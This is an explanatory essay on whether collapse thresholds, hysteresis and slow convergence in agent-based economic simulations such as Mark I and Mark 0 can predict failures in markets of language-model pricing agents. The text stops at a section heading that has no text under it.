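# Do collapse thresholds and slow convergence in agent-based economies predict how markets of AI agents behave?

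## Agent-based economies, AI markets and the terms for comparing them

Programs that run on language models can now manage a small shop by setting prices, ordering stock and responding to rivals' price cuts. Before many such programs trade with one another for real money, a developer or regulator can observe them in a simulated market. If that market looks healthy for 300 rounds, with steady prices and no bankrupt sellers, what can they conclude about round 10,000?

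Some of the whole economies that economists simulate on computers stay healthy until one condition passes a certain value, and then collapse. Many also take so long to settle that a short simulation gives a false picture of where they end up. Whether either finding carries over to markets of AI programs depends on how similar those markets are to the simulated economies, and on what "carry over" means.

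### What an agent-based model is

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual actors follow set rules and the modeller observes the behaviour of the whole instead of assuming it. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe the method as a way of representing the behaviour of individuals to study social phenomena. The modeller creates a population of households, firms or banks in software, gives each its own cash, stock or employees, and writes rules for how each one acts. A rule can be as loose as "seek greater utility" or as specific as Axtell and Farmer's example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% if its inventory exceeds a target. The modeller writes no rule for the unemployment rate or the general price level, which result from the actors' interactions.

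Agent-based models are usually contrasted with representative-agent models, in which one household stands in for all households and one firm for all firms. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a paper on software for agent-based economies, points out that standard macroeconomic models typically, though not always, take this form. If everyone is the same and nobody affects anybody else, the economy is the individual scaled up, and a large crisis needs a large shock from outside. In *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013), Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues argue that such models leave out how crises can start small. When one firm lays off ten workers, those workers stop buying from other firms, which may then lay off workers of their own. A model needs at least some separate actors to show such a chain.

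This freedom can make any single result look arbitrary, because even the simplest of these models have ten or so adjustable numbers, plus many choices about rules. A single run establishes very little. Axtell and Farmer liken it to a small theorem that if the actors start in states S and follow behaviours B, they will be in states S′ after N interactions. A run of 300 steps therefore establishes only where these actors are after 300 steps, and anything about step 10,000 is an inference. Most such models also draw random numbers, so modellers repeat the run with different draws to find out how much of the outcome was due to chance.

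### What an AI market is

An AI agent is a language model (or, in older work, another kind of learning program) that repeatedly observes, decides and acts without a person choosing each step. In an AI market, such agents set prices or trade, either with one another or with people.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a simple AI market in which five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same good for 365 days. Every day each firm sees some of its rivals' prices from the day before, along with its own cash, stock and recent history, then sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. The shoppers are simple programs that each look at a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 per unit of stock, 2 a day in overheads and a tax on its cash. If its cash drops below zero, it leaves the market permanently.

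A market of AI agents is very nearly an agent-based model in which a language model replaces the written rule. An economist can read a rule such as "lower prices by 5%", change it to 6% and see what happens, but nobody can read a language model's pricing policy that way. The policy may also shift as the agent's history grows or when the developer installs a new version. So a threshold that holds for firms with fixed rules may not hold for AI agents, and researchers have to test whether it does.

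### Phases and thresholds

Water in a pipe in an unheated house still runs after cooling from 20°C to 5°C, but cooling from 1°C to −1°C normally freezes it, given time, and makes the pipe useless.

For water in a pipe, temperature is the control parameter, the condition that an experimenter varies. Liquid water is a phase, a range of conditions within which the system behaves in the same general way. A frozen pipe no longer carries water, so 0°C is also a collapse threshold, the value of a control parameter beyond which the system ends in a failed state. The control parameter might be an interest rate in a simulated economy, or the number of AI traders or of offers each shopper compares in an AI market.

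Gualdi and colleagues think researchers should begin studying an agent-based model by mapping its phases and the boundaries between them. A small change in conditions has a small effect well inside a phase, but it can transform the whole system near a boundary, where large swings can persist even with a very large number of actors. A test that finds the system healthy at one setting is therefore much more useful if we know how far that setting is from the nearest boundary.

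### Two valleys

Clean, still water can stay liquid several degrees below 0°C until a knock or a speck of dust triggers freezing. In such cases, temperature alone doesn't determine whether the water is liquid or frozen.

A market is bistable when it has two stable states under the same conditions, and history or chance decides which one it is in. A ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them illustrates this. The ball's position represents the state of the market, healthy in the left valley and failed in the right, and the shape of the landscape represents the conditions. The market is bistable as long as both valleys exist.

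Suppose conditions change so that the left valley gets shallower and finally disappears. The ball then rolls into the right valley. Reversing the change brings the left valley back, but the ball stays where it is until the right valley disappears. This is hysteresis, in which a system tips at one value of a condition on the way up and tips back at a different value on the way down. For example, a market might fail when AI agents make up 60% of traders and recover only once their share falls below 40%, so reducing the share to 55% would not restore it.

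Ordinary market noise shakes the landscape a little. A ball in a shallow valley may jiggle for a very long time before several shoves in the same direction carry it over the ridge. Until then it is in a metastable state, which looks stable for a long time but eventually ends through a chance fluctuation. A pit too deep for any shove to lift the ball out is an absorbing state, which a system cannot leave once it has entered. Permanent bankruptcy in *Agent Bazaar* is an absorbing state for the firm concerned.

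Many systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they near a threshold, which is called critical slowing down. In the landscape picture, the valley floor flattens near the threshold, so the ball takes longer to roll back.

### How long is long enough?

The transient is the part of a run before the system has settled, and the equilibration time is the number of steps the system needs to settle. When a post office opens with nobody in line, for example, the early minutes are the transient. The first customers hardly wait, so an average taken over the first ten minutes understates the normal wait.

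The time a system takes to reach equilibrium can vary enormously with its load. Suppose one clerk serves customers who arrive at random, and ρ is their arrival rate as a fraction of the rate at which the clerk can serve them. In the simplest textbook model, the average number of people present settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 19 at ρ = 0.95. If the office starts empty, the effect of that start fades over roughly a dozen average service times at ρ = 0.5 and more than 1,500 at ρ = 0.95. Above ρ = 1, the line grows without limit. But at ρ = 1.02 it grows by only about two people for every hundred served, so somebody watching the first hour could hardly tell it from the line at ρ = 0.95.

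Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is E[Y<sub>t</sub>], the expected value of some measured variable Y, such as unemployment, at step t. Modellers estimate it by averaging Y<sub>t</sub> over many runs. The second is the long-run value, which is the limit of E[Y<sub>t</sub>] as t grows, if there is a limit. To estimate the long-run value, the modeller must choose how many steps to run, how many early steps to discard and how many runs to make, and a bad choice on any of these can make the estimate inaccurate.

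A system is ergodic if one sufficiently long run gives the same averages as many independent runs, whatever the starting point. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and each run consists of drawing one at random and tossing it repeatedly. Across many runs, 75% of all tosses come up heads, but any one long run gives either about 50% or exactly 100%, however long it continues. This process is therefore not ergodic. Returning the coin to the bag and drawing again before every toss would make it ergodic.

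When a market has two stable states, one very long healthy run may not reveal how many other runs would have failed. Vandin and colleagues check for this by comparing the average from one long run with the average over many separate runs, and they treat a clear gap as evidence that the system is not ergodic. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two averages will also match, and both will be wrong, if no run lasted long enough to leave the stable state where they all started.

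### Three ways a healthy short run misleads

If the market that looked fine for 300 rounds has failed by round 10,000, at least three different things could have happened.

**The conditions crossed a threshold.** The test had five AI sellers, and the real market grew to fifty. The test result was correct for five sellers, but a longer test with five would not have helped predict the larger market. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on sudden climate change, describes a system under changing outside conditions as dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)), where x is the state and λ is the outside condition. The system tips when λ passes a value at which the stable state vanishes or becomes unstable.

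They also describe systems that tip because a condition changes too fast. In their simplest model, the resting point moves at a steady speed r and the system closes the gap at a rate m, so it trails behind by a distance r/m. If that distance exceeds the radius R within which the system can still recover, the system tips, even though a stable state existed at every moment. For example, sellers might cope with a 20% rise in costs spread over a year but go out of business if it came overnight.

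**A chance event tipped a system with two stable states.** Conditions stay the same throughout. Suppose each round carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a shock large enough to push the market out of its healthy state and into the other. The market has about a 94% chance of staying healthy through a 300-round test, but about a 14% chance of staying healthy through 10,000 rounds.

**The system was heading towards failure from the start.** This can happen without bad luck or a change in conditions. For example, a firm with the starting cash and costs used in *Agent Bazaar*, ignoring the tax, loses its overheads of 2 a day if it sells everything at the price it paid. It stays open with a steady price for 250 days and goes bankrupt on day 251. A test that stopped on day 200 and recorded only prices and the number of open firms would have missed the problem, but tracking the cash balance would have revealed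 it in the first week.

*Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (Pasion and Magpantay, 2026) defines this situation precisely. For a chosen quantity and a speed s below which its changes count as slow, let T<sub>s</sub> be the first moment at which the quantity changes faster than s. A starting point is transient, for a chosen time T, if T < T<sub>s</sub> < ∞, which means the quantity stays slow for longer than T but not forever. The paper's main example is an epidemic in which the number of infected people stays near zero for a long time while the susceptible population slowly changes. In the landscape picture, the ball is still rolling on a nearly level stretch. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) describes one way such a stretch arises, as the remnant of a valley that exists under slightly different conditions.

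These cases may look identical on a chart of the first 300 rounds, but they call for different tests. Thirty-three separate runs of 300 rounds contain about as many rounds as one run of 10,000, so they are about as likely to catch a rare shock that has the same odds in every round. But they can't show the outcome of a slide that ends at round 4,000, because each run stops at round 300. Neither design will reveal a threshold if all the runs use the same conditions. Real cases can also combine these dangers. For example, a slow slide may lower resistance to shocks until an ordinary one is enough to cause a collapse.

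### What "predict" could mean

The strictest meaning of "predict" is that the numbers match. If a simulated economy collapses when some ratio passes 0.7, an AI market should also collapse when the corresponding ratio is near 0.7. This is a demanding standard. Axtell and Farmer distinguish models that only illustrate a mechanism, models that reproduce aggregate data, and models that use data on individuals to determine agents' behaviour and so recreate or predict economic events. They consider work of the last type to be at an early stage, even for economies of people and firms, which economists have measured for decades.

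A looser meaning is that the same mechanism causes failure in both systems. In Mark I and Mark 0, two simulated economies that Gualdi and colleagues study, that mechanism is an imbalance between how readily firms hire and how readily they fire. An AI market could contain a similar imbalance, for instance if sellers cut prices faster than they raise them, and fail because of it at an entirely different threshold. Supporting this claim requires changing the suspected cause in the AI market and checking whether the failure goes away, because a collapse that looks similar on a chart is weak evidence.

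In the loosest sense of "predict", simulated economies help evaluators decide which kinds of failure to look for. Gualdi and colleagues defend their models largely on this ground. They say their claims are about the models and need not apply to the real economy, and they argue that "not missing important scenarios" is worth a great deal. This standard is the easiest to meet, perhaps too easy, because almost any complicated system can collapse or settle slowly. A list of possible failures is useful only if it leads to a test the evaluator would not otherwise have run, such as tracking cash as well as prices, or lowering a control parameter again after raising it.

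## How unequal hiring and firing collapses a simulated economy

The economist Domenico Delli Gatti and collaborators built a small simulated economy called Mark I, in which large swings in unemployment seem to persist however long it runs. While looking for the cause, Gualdi and colleagues found a collapse threshold. They had first rewritten the model to keep the total amount of money fixed, which rules out uncontrolled money creation as a cause. Both versions have the threshold, and the numbers below come from the rewritten one.

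### One step of Mark I

The economy contains firms, households and one bank. Firms make a single good that they cannot store, each worker makes one unit per step, and every worker earns a wage of 1. A step might stand for a quarter of a year, and it runs in this order:

1. **Prices and output.** Each firm checks whether it sold everything in the last step and whether its price was above or below the average. A firm that sold out raises its output target if its price was above average, and raises its price if it was below. A firm with unsold goods cuts its price if it was above average, and cuts its output target if its price was already below. Each change is a random percentage between 0 and 10%.
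2. **Loans.** A firm without enough cash to pay the workers it wants asks the bank for a loan. The bank charges the baseline interest rate multiplied by 1 + ln(1 + ℓ), where ℓ is the firm's debt (including the new loan) divided by its cash. The firm takes the whole loan if the rate is below 5%, a shrinking part of it between 5% and 10%, and nothing above 10%.
3. **Jobs.** Firms with too many workers dismiss some at random. Firms with vacancies, and the money to fill them, hire at random from the unemployed.
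4. **Production.** Firms make their goods and pay wages.
5. **Shopping.** Each household sets aside 80% of its savings to spend, picks three firms at random and buys from the cheapest first. It saves whatever it could not spend.
6. **Accounts.** Firms pay interest, repay 5% of their debt and hand 20% of any profit to their owner. A firm whose cash is below zero goes bankrupt, and the other firms and the households share the loss. The owner then pays for a replacement firm with an average price and output.

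A high baseline interest rate slows hiring without slowing firing, because it leads indebted firms to turn down part of their loans. At a baseline of 1%, a firm starts doing this only when its debt is about 54 times its cash. At 2%, the threshold is about 3.5 times its cash, and at 3% it is slightly less than its cash. A firm that borrows less than it needs can't hire everyone it wanted and may have to dismiss people, while a firm that wants to shrink faces no comparable limit.

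### The jump at 2.1%

Gualdi and colleagues ran this economy with 100 firms and with 1,000, always with ten households per firm, and varied the baseline rate. For each rate, they discarded the first 50,000 steps and averaged unemployment over 100,000. Unemployment stayed close to zero up to a rate of about 2.1%. Above that, output collapsed and almost everyone lost their job. In single runs with 1,000 firms, unemployment after 5,000 steps was around 1% or less at a rate of 1.9% and about 88% at 2.5%. Some of the averages for rates between 2.1% and 3.1% are intermediate only because the economy takes much longer to settle at those rates.

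The economy still jumps when the loan rule has no abrupt cutoff. In the original Mark I, firms cut their borrowing by a fifth as soon as the rate they are offered passes 5%. The rewritten version replaces that cut with the gradual one described above. The exact figure of 2.1% is much less meaningful than the jump itself, because it falls if firms adjust prices and output in smaller steps or if households compare fewer firms.

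Gualdi and colleagues also measured how much of the hiring and firing that firms wanted took place. As the interest rate rose, hiring fell further behind firing until the economy collapsed. The imbalance may have caused the collapse, but a higher interest rate also changes debts and profits, which could have caused it instead. A cleaner test is to remove interest and set the speeds of hiring and firing directly.

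### Mark 0: setting the two speeds directly

Mark 0 is the stripped-down model built for this purpose. It has no interest rate. It models firms individually but lumps all households into a single budget, which in the main runs is half the sum of their savings and wages.

Let Y be a firm's output, which equals its number of workers, and let D be the demand for its goods. From one step to the next, output changes as follows:

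- If D is greater than Y, the firm hires, and its new output is Y + η<sub>+</sub>(D − Y), as long as there are enough unemployed people to hire.
- If D is less than Y, the firm fires, and its new output is Y − η<sub>−</sub>(Y − D).

The hiring speed η<sub>+</sub> and the firing speed η<sub>−</sub> are both numbers between 0 and 1. If η<sub>+</sub> is 0.3, a firm with 100 workers and orders for 120 units hires 6 people. If η<sub>−</sub> is 0.5, the same firm with orders for 80 units fires 10. Prices follow a rule close to the one in Mark I. A firm with unmet orders raises its price if that price is below the average, and a firm with unsold goods cuts its price if that price is above the average.

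Firms may hire more slowly than they fire because recruiting takes time and money, new workers may need equipment that hasn't arrived, and managers may react more strongly to bad news than to good. Labour laws can have the opposite effect by making dismissal slow.

The ratio R = η<sub>+</sub>/η<sub>−</sub> measures the imbalance between hiring and firing speeds. If firms can borrow without limit, unemployment jumps from 0 to 100% as R falls below a critical value, R<sub>c</sub>. In one run with 10,000 firms, η<sub>+</sub> was 0.5 and η<sub>−</sub> was 0.3, so R was 5/3, and the economy reached full employment. In another, the speeds were swapped, so R was 3/5, and everyone ended up unemployed. Both runs started with half the workforce unemployed. Changing both speeds while keeping their ratio fixed affects only how fast the economy reaches its final state.

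Mark 0 has nine adjustable numbers besides the number of firms. Apart from the balance between hiring and firing, only the limit on firms' debt added new phases, including one with recurring crises.

### Why the losses feed on themselves

Without price changes, a Mark 0 economy can stay at any level of employment. Suppose 95 out of 100 people have jobs, wages total 95, and households also have savings of 95. Households spend half of the combined 190, which at a price of 1 buys the 95 units that firms made. The same is true if 50 people have jobs, or 10, as long as savings still equal wages. In each case, firms sell everything they make and have no reason to hire. Firms hold the money that poorer households no longer have.

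Nothing pulls the economy back to full employment, so a small, steady push in one direction can move it a long way. Price changes provide that push. At any moment, some firms charge slightly less than average and have more orders than goods, while others charge slightly more and have unsold goods.

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers who each make one unit, half work at low-priced firms with orders for 550 units and half at high-priced firms with orders for 450. Total orders match total output. With η<sub>+</sub> at 0.3, the low-priced firms hire 15 people. With η<sub>−</sub> at 0.5, the high-priced firms fire 25. The economy loses ten jobs, 1% of the total, although every firm sensibly moved its output towards its own orders.

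The ten people who lost their jobs also lost their wages, so households have less to spend. Savings cushion the fall for only a step or two if households spend half of what they have each step. Total orders therefore shrink along with total output. Once again, about half the firms have too many orders and half have too few, and another 1% of jobs disappears. After 100 steps, 37% of the jobs are left. If we swap the hiring and firing speeds, the economy grows 1% a step until nobody is left to hire.

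If households had a fixed budget that didn't depend on wages, the decline would stop by itself. Output would fall while total orders stayed the same, so unmet orders would pile up and hiring would catch up with firing. Similarly, in an AI market whose shoppers bring money from outside, sellers that shrink faster than they grow would not reduce their customers' spending, though the market may fail in other ways.

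A single firm is enough to produce the loop. Gualdi and colleagues reduced Mark 0 to one firm whose price p moves randomly around 1. When p is below 1, output grows by the fraction η<sub>+</sub>(1/p − 1), and when p is above 1, it shrinks by η<sub>−</sub>(1 − 1/p). At the hiring and firing speeds that led to collapse, a price of 0.95 adds 1.6% to output and a price of 1.05 removes 2.4%. The one-firm model has the same two phases as the full model, so this collapse depends on spending that falls when output does, not on layoffs spreading between firms. The recurring crises do need separate firms, since they disappear in the one-firm version.

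### Where the threshold lies

In the example with 1,000 workers, the economy would be balanced at R = 1, when firms hire exactly as fast as they fire. The real threshold is a little lower. For small price changes and even smaller hiring and firing speeds, Gualdi and colleagues derive

R<sub>c</sub> ≈ 1 − γ(2 + β)² / (2(1 + β)).

γ is the largest fraction by which a firm can change its price in one step, so γ = 0.1 allows changes of up to 10%. β measures how strongly households react to prices. At β = 0 households spend the same amount at every firm whatever it charges, and at β = 2 a firm whose price is 10% above average takes in about 18% less money than a firm charging the average price.

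The derivation compares average unmet orders, which make firms hire, with average unsold goods, which make them fire. R<sub>c</sub> would be 1 if the two were equal, but unmet orders are larger for two reasons. A price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower than it began, so prices tend to be a little low. Compared with a price of 1, a given sum of money also buys 11% more at 0.9 but only 9% less at 1.1. The economy can therefore survive even if firms hire somewhat more slowly than they fire. Unemployment drifts upwards below R<sub>c</sub> and downwards above it. At R<sub>c</sub>, it has no drift and wanders slowly and widely.

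For β = 2 and γ = 0.1, the fraction (2 + β)²/(2(1 + β)) is 16/6, or about 2.67, so R<sub>c</sub> is about 1 − 0.267 = 0.73. The run that collapsed had R = 0.6 and the run that reached full employment had R = 1.67, so both matched the formula. This is weak evidence for the formula, because any threshold between 0.6 and 1.67 would also have matched. Gualdi and colleagues tested it better by mapping the boundary in simulations over many pairs of speeds. The formula matched well when both speeds were small, for β up to about 4. Speeds of 0.3 and 0.5 are not small, so 0.73 is only a rough figure for those two runs.

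The formula gives these thresholds for other values:

| Buyers' price sensitivity β | R<sub>c</sub> at γ = 0.01 | R<sub>c</sub> at γ = 0.05 | R<sub>c</sub> at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

A higher β lowers R<sub>c</sub>, so an economy with choosier buyers can tolerate a greater imbalance before it collapses. At β = 4 and γ = 0.1, firms could hire at two-thirds the speed they fire without the economy collapsing.

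Choosier buyers (a higher β) protect the full-employment phase, even though they also increase unemployment and the size of its fluctuations. In the first draft of their paper, from July 2013, Gualdi and colleagues concluded from these increases that a higher β makes the economy more unstable. The final version still reports the increases but adds the protective effect. When buyers are choosier, the same difference in price produces a bigger gap between orders and output. Firms with low prices sell out, leaving households with money they had meant to spend. These extra savings support demand later and also raise the average price.

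The effect on the average price is very small, though, and it disappears if shoppers who find the cheapest seller sold out go on to a more expensive one, as they do in Mark I. This model can't show whether shopping software that compares every offer would make an AI market safer or more fragile. What shoppers do when the cheapest seller runs out may matter more than how choosy they are.

### A jump is not the same as two stable states

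Gualdi and colleagues' results show one long-run outcome at any given R, and that outcome changes abruptly as R crosses R<sub>c</sub>. This is not bistability, although they describe full employment and full unemployment as "two stable attractors" and write that near the threshold the system "jumps between the two equilibria".

Their follow-up paper, *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015), supports this reading. They note that the long-run state of Mark 0 does not depend, statistically, on how the economy starts out, whereas in a bistable economy it would.

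The economy therefore behaves like a ball in a flat-bottomed trough, with full employment at the left wall and full unemployment at the right, rather than a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge. R sets the trough's tilt, which is to the left when R is slightly above R<sub>c</sub> and to the right when it is slightly below. Because there is no ridge or dip between the walls, a very small change in tilt eventually sends the ball from one end to the other.

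The economy jumps near the threshold because conditions cross it, not because random shocks knock the economy from one stable state into another. In Mark I, the interest rate each firm pays can include random noise. If the economy is close to the threshold, a small change in rates can push conditions across it and back, and the economy swings between boom and bust. Gualdi and colleagues think this explains the large swings that first caught their attention.

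If the trough picture is right, raising R just above R<sub>c</sub> should bring jobs back to a collapsed economy, however slowly, whereas with hysteresis R would have to go well past the point at which the collapse began. To test for hysteresis, one could run the same economy twice at the same R, starting once near full employment and once near full unemployment, and check whether both runs end at the same level of employment. In a later version of Mark 0, a temporary shock can leave the economy permanently depressed, which is closer to having two stable states.

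### What survives when the rules change

Wages are fixed in both models, but a real firm in trouble can cut pay instead of jobs. Gualdi and colleagues therefore let wages vary. A profitable firm with unmet orders raises pay, by more when unemployment is low, and a loss-making firm with unsold goods cuts it, by more when unemployment is high. Prices then rise over time when the economy is doing well and fall when it has collapsed. When debt limits are generous, the jump at R<sub>c</sub> remains.

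The 2013 draft compared two versions of the wage rule, only one of which also made a firm consider how its price compared with the average before it changed pay. Gualdi and colleagues found the jump at the threshold under both versions. But under one, regular swings in the economy persisted at any size, while under the other, the fluctuations faded as the number of firms grew. They had no clear explanation for the difference.

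Another plausible change, made in the follow-up paper, removes the jump itself. Firms deep in debt hire more slowly and fire faster, while firms with plenty of cash do the reverse. The model multiplies a firm's hiring speed by 1 − ΓΦ and its firing speed by 1 + ΓΦ, where Φ is the firm's debt divided by its wage bill and Γ is the strength of the reaction. Φ is negative if the firm has cash in hand.

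This works as a brake. As jobs disappear, money moves from households to firms, and wage bills shrink. The remaining firms look richer relative to their size, so they hire more readily and fire less. Employment stops falling when the effective ratio of the two speeds has climbed back to R<sub>c</sub>. For an economy with no debt limit and R below R<sub>c</sub>, Gualdi and colleagues estimate the share of people with jobs, ε, from

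Γ/ε = (R<sub>c</sub> − R)/(R<sub>c</sub> + R) + Γ.

At R = R<sub>c</sub> this gives ε = 1, and employment declines smoothly as R falls further. The transition is now continuous, so employment does not jump at R<sub>c</sub>.

Even a continuous decline can be steep. The simulations used a Γ of 0.001 or less. If R<sub>c</sub> is 0.98 and Γ is 0.001, half of all jobs are gone when R falls to 0.978, and only about 2% of people are employed at R = 0.9. An evaluator who tested a few widely spaced values of R could hardly distinguish this from a jump. If the brake were a hundred times stronger, with Γ at 0.1, the same formula would leave about 70% of people employed at R = 0.9.

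The two versions also differ in how much warning precedes the collapse. In the continuous one, fluctuations in employment become larger and slower as R approaches the threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the version with the jump, Gualdi and colleagues found no slow component in the fluctuations, even close to the threshold. So a simulated market that shows no critical slowing down may still be close to collapse.

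### The objection about arbitrary rules

The modellers chose rules such as having households visit three firms and letting firms change their prices by up to 10%, and a critic can reasonably ask whether other choices would have changed the results. Gualdi and colleagues accept that this is a real weakness. They say such models suffer from what the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of high dimensional spaces". Fitting all their parameters to real data is close to hopeless.

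Other modellers have tried to deal with this by requiring the rules to be consistent with one another, or by basing them on data about how firms and households actually decide. In the follow-up paper, Gualdi and colleagues welcome both approaches but find reliable data too scarce to determine the rules of even a model as simple as Mark 0. They therefore give up on exact numbers, at least for now, and ask only what kinds of behaviour are possible. They argue that the phases of an economy may not depend on the details of what each firm does, just as many substances have solid, liquid and gas phases although their molecules have little in common. Instabilities and crises kept appearing in the many variants of the model they tested.

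A systematic search is better evidence than testing variants picked by hand, which can miss the one that matters. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) examines 14 parameters in Mark 0 to find the combinations that most affect the model's behaviour. Bouchaud, who took part in this work, describes the results in *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024). In models of this kind, two or three combinations usually account for most of the sensitivity, and changing the others makes hardly any difference. In Mark 0, the sensitive combinations pointed towards nearby phase boundaries, and a search algorithm that followed them found all four phases identified in earlier work.

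This kind of search addresses the worry about numbers well, but it is weaker on the worry about rules because it varies only the numbers. When firms began to react to their own finances, the jump became a continuous decline. The finding that there is a good phase and a bad phase, separated by a boundary that depends on hiring and firing, has held up well. But the boundary's location depends on nearly everything in the model, and whether the economy collapses abruptly or declines steeply but continuously depends on the rules.

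The value 0.73 is of no use for AI markets, but it may be useful to compare how quickly AI sellers expand when they have too many orders with how quickly they contract when they have too few. An evaluator could measure both rates, then check whether the sellers' spending supports their own customers. If it does, and the sellers contract much faster than they expand, this kind of collapse is worth testing for directly.

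In the original paper, Gualdi and colleagues limit their claims to the models themselves. They say that Mark 0 may contradict some known facts about real economies and isn't necessarily the best starting point. They defend such simplification with an example from Archimedes, who proved in the first book of *On Floating Bodies* that the surface of the Earth is a sphere, then treated it as flat in the second because the curvature didn't affect the problem.

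Bouchaud writes that the rules in Mark 0 are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally. They may correctly describe how a normal economy becomes unstable, but we shouldn't expect firms, households or the central bank to keep behaving the same way once it has collapsed. A simulated economy that stays at 100% unemployment while every firm still adjusts its prices by a few per cent is therefore not a forecast.

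## Recurring crises and failed recoveries in simulated economies

In the runs described so far, which let firms borrow without limit, Mark 0 collapses only if R, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed, is below R<sub>c</sub>. When Gualdi and colleagues capped borrowing, an economy with R far above R<sub>c</sub> could suffer repeated crises, even though conditions stayed the same and there were no outside shocks. In a later version of the model, a temporary shock can push the economy into a depression that continues long after conditions have returned to normal.

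### The debt limit and the four phases

The debt limit Θ is the most a firm may owe, as a multiple of its wage bill. If Θ is 2, a firm that pays 100 in wages each step fails when its debt reaches 200. With probability f, the failed firm closes and households lose savings equal to its debt. Otherwise, another firm with enough cash pays off the debt, and the failed firm keeps operating with the same workers. If no firm has enough cash, the failed firm closes anyway.

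In the main runs, a closed firm has a 10% chance of reopening at each step. It reopens with no debt and with enough cash, taken from household savings, to pay one round of wages.

R and Θ together determine which of four phases the economy is in:

| Phase | Conditions | What happens to unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Full unemployment | R below R<sub>c</sub> | Almost everyone loses their job |
| Residual unemployment | R above R<sub>c</sub>, low Θ | It settles at a steady level, as high as 50% when R is close to R<sub>c</sub> |
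| Endogenous crises | R above R<sub>c</sub>, intermediate Θ | It stays near zero most of the time, with sharp spikes at almost regular intervals |
| Full employment | R above R<sub>c</sub>, high Θ | It stays near zero |

The crises are endogenous, meaning that they come from within the economy. They occur only at intermediate debt limits, so an evaluator who tested only a very strict limit and a very loose one would miss them.

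### How firms fail together

When R is well above R<sub>c</sub>, firms hire readily and tend to employ slightly too many people. They can't store what they don't sell, so on average they lose a little money each step and borrow to cover it. Because the total amount of money is fixed, their losses become household savings. For a long time, nearly everyone has work and households get richer, while firms' debts rise slowly towards the limit.

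A hypothetical firm reopens with 100 in cash, pays 100 in wages each step and makes a net loss of 1 per step. A debt limit of 2 lets it owe up to twice its wages per step, or 200. It can therefore lose 300 before it fails, which takes 300 steps. After 250 steps it owes 150 and has 50 steps left.

At this point a few unlucky firms reach the limit and close. Households lose savings and wages, so they spend less. If our firm's sales fall by 10, it loses 11 per step and fails in 5 steps instead of 50. Firing workers may make things worse, because a smaller wage bill lowers the limit. If the firm cuts its wages from 100 to 75, its debt of 150 is already at the limit. Its failure then reduces spending again, and a wave of bankruptcies follows.

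The wave of failures also sets up the next one. Each closed firm has a 10% chance of reopening at each step, so nine out of ten reopen within 22 steps. Firms that might have failed hundreds of steps apart now restart at nearly the same time with similar finances, and drift towards the limit together.

If the debt limit is low, firms fail and reopen at a steady rate, so debts don't build up across the whole economy. If it is high, households have enough savings to absorb the failures without cutting their spending below what firms can produce.

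The waves stay surprisingly regular, even though firms differ and reopen at random times. Gualdi, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) write in *Endogenous crisis waves* that they "first disbelieved" the result. To check it, they removed prices, wages and workers from the model. The simplified model represents each firm by a single number, its debt relative to its assets, which moves at random but drifts towards a limit. Each failure speeds up this drift for every other firm, and failed firms return at random times with no debt.

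This version is simple enough to solve mathematically. It always has a steady state, in which failures and reopenings balance, but under some conditions that state is unstable and any small bunching of failures grows into waves. In one case, Gualdi and colleagues calculated that waves would begin when the reopening rate passed about 35.15 in the model's own units. Waves appeared at that value in their numerical solution of the equations, and a simulation of 100,000 firms gave identical results.

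The feedback is easiest to understand in a variant where only the surviving firms absorb a failed firm's debt. At a feedback strength of 1, each failure moves the survivors, in total, as far towards the limit as a new firm must move to fail, so each failure causes about one more. Above 1, there is no steady state and the waves begin abruptly. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) compares this regime to epilepsy, in which too many neurons fire together.

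The waves persist even if firms fail some random time after passing the debt limit, as long as the delay is short enough. They also persist if firms reopen with somewhat different finances, but disappear if the differences are large enough. The main version can also show critical slowing down just short of the threshold, where a disturbance sets off waves that take a long time to fade.

### Preventing crises and postponing them

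The crises depend on who pays for bankruptcies. In runs with fixed wages and R = 3, Gualdi and colleagues found that the crisis phase disappeared when f was 0.81 or lower, so that other firms could rescue at least about a fifth of failing firms. It also disappeared when profitable firms paid households at least 25% of their profits and cash reserves, instead of 2% of profits alone. Both changes support household spending. With either change, unemployment fell smoothly as the debt limit rose.

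These figures are not general safety margins. When Gualdi and colleagues let wages change, the four phases remained, but their boundaries hardly moved with f. Faster wage adjustment shrank the crisis phase instead, by letting inflation reduce the burden of debt.

An AI market would need similar conditions to produce recurring waves of failures. Sellers would have to run up debts or use up their cash at similar rates, each failure would have to hurt the remaining sellers, and new sellers would have to replace the failed ones. *Agent Bazaar* doesn't replace failed sellers, so it could produce one wave but not a series. If shoppers bring money from outside the market, the remaining sellers may even gain customers when one fails.

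Emergency lending can make crises milder without removing their cause. Gualdi and colleagues simulated 10,000 firms with R = 2 and a debt limit of 2, which puts the economy in the crisis phase. They then reran the simulation with a central bank that raised the limit to 10 whenever unemployment passed 10%. The spikes in unemployment became smaller but more frequent, so the policy would have looked successful to someone who observed only one crisis. Gualdi and colleagues describe this as if the economy could not fully release its accumulated stress. This is probably because the firms saved by the higher limit keep their debts, so they are already in trouble when the normal limit returns.

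### A central bank that reacts too strongly

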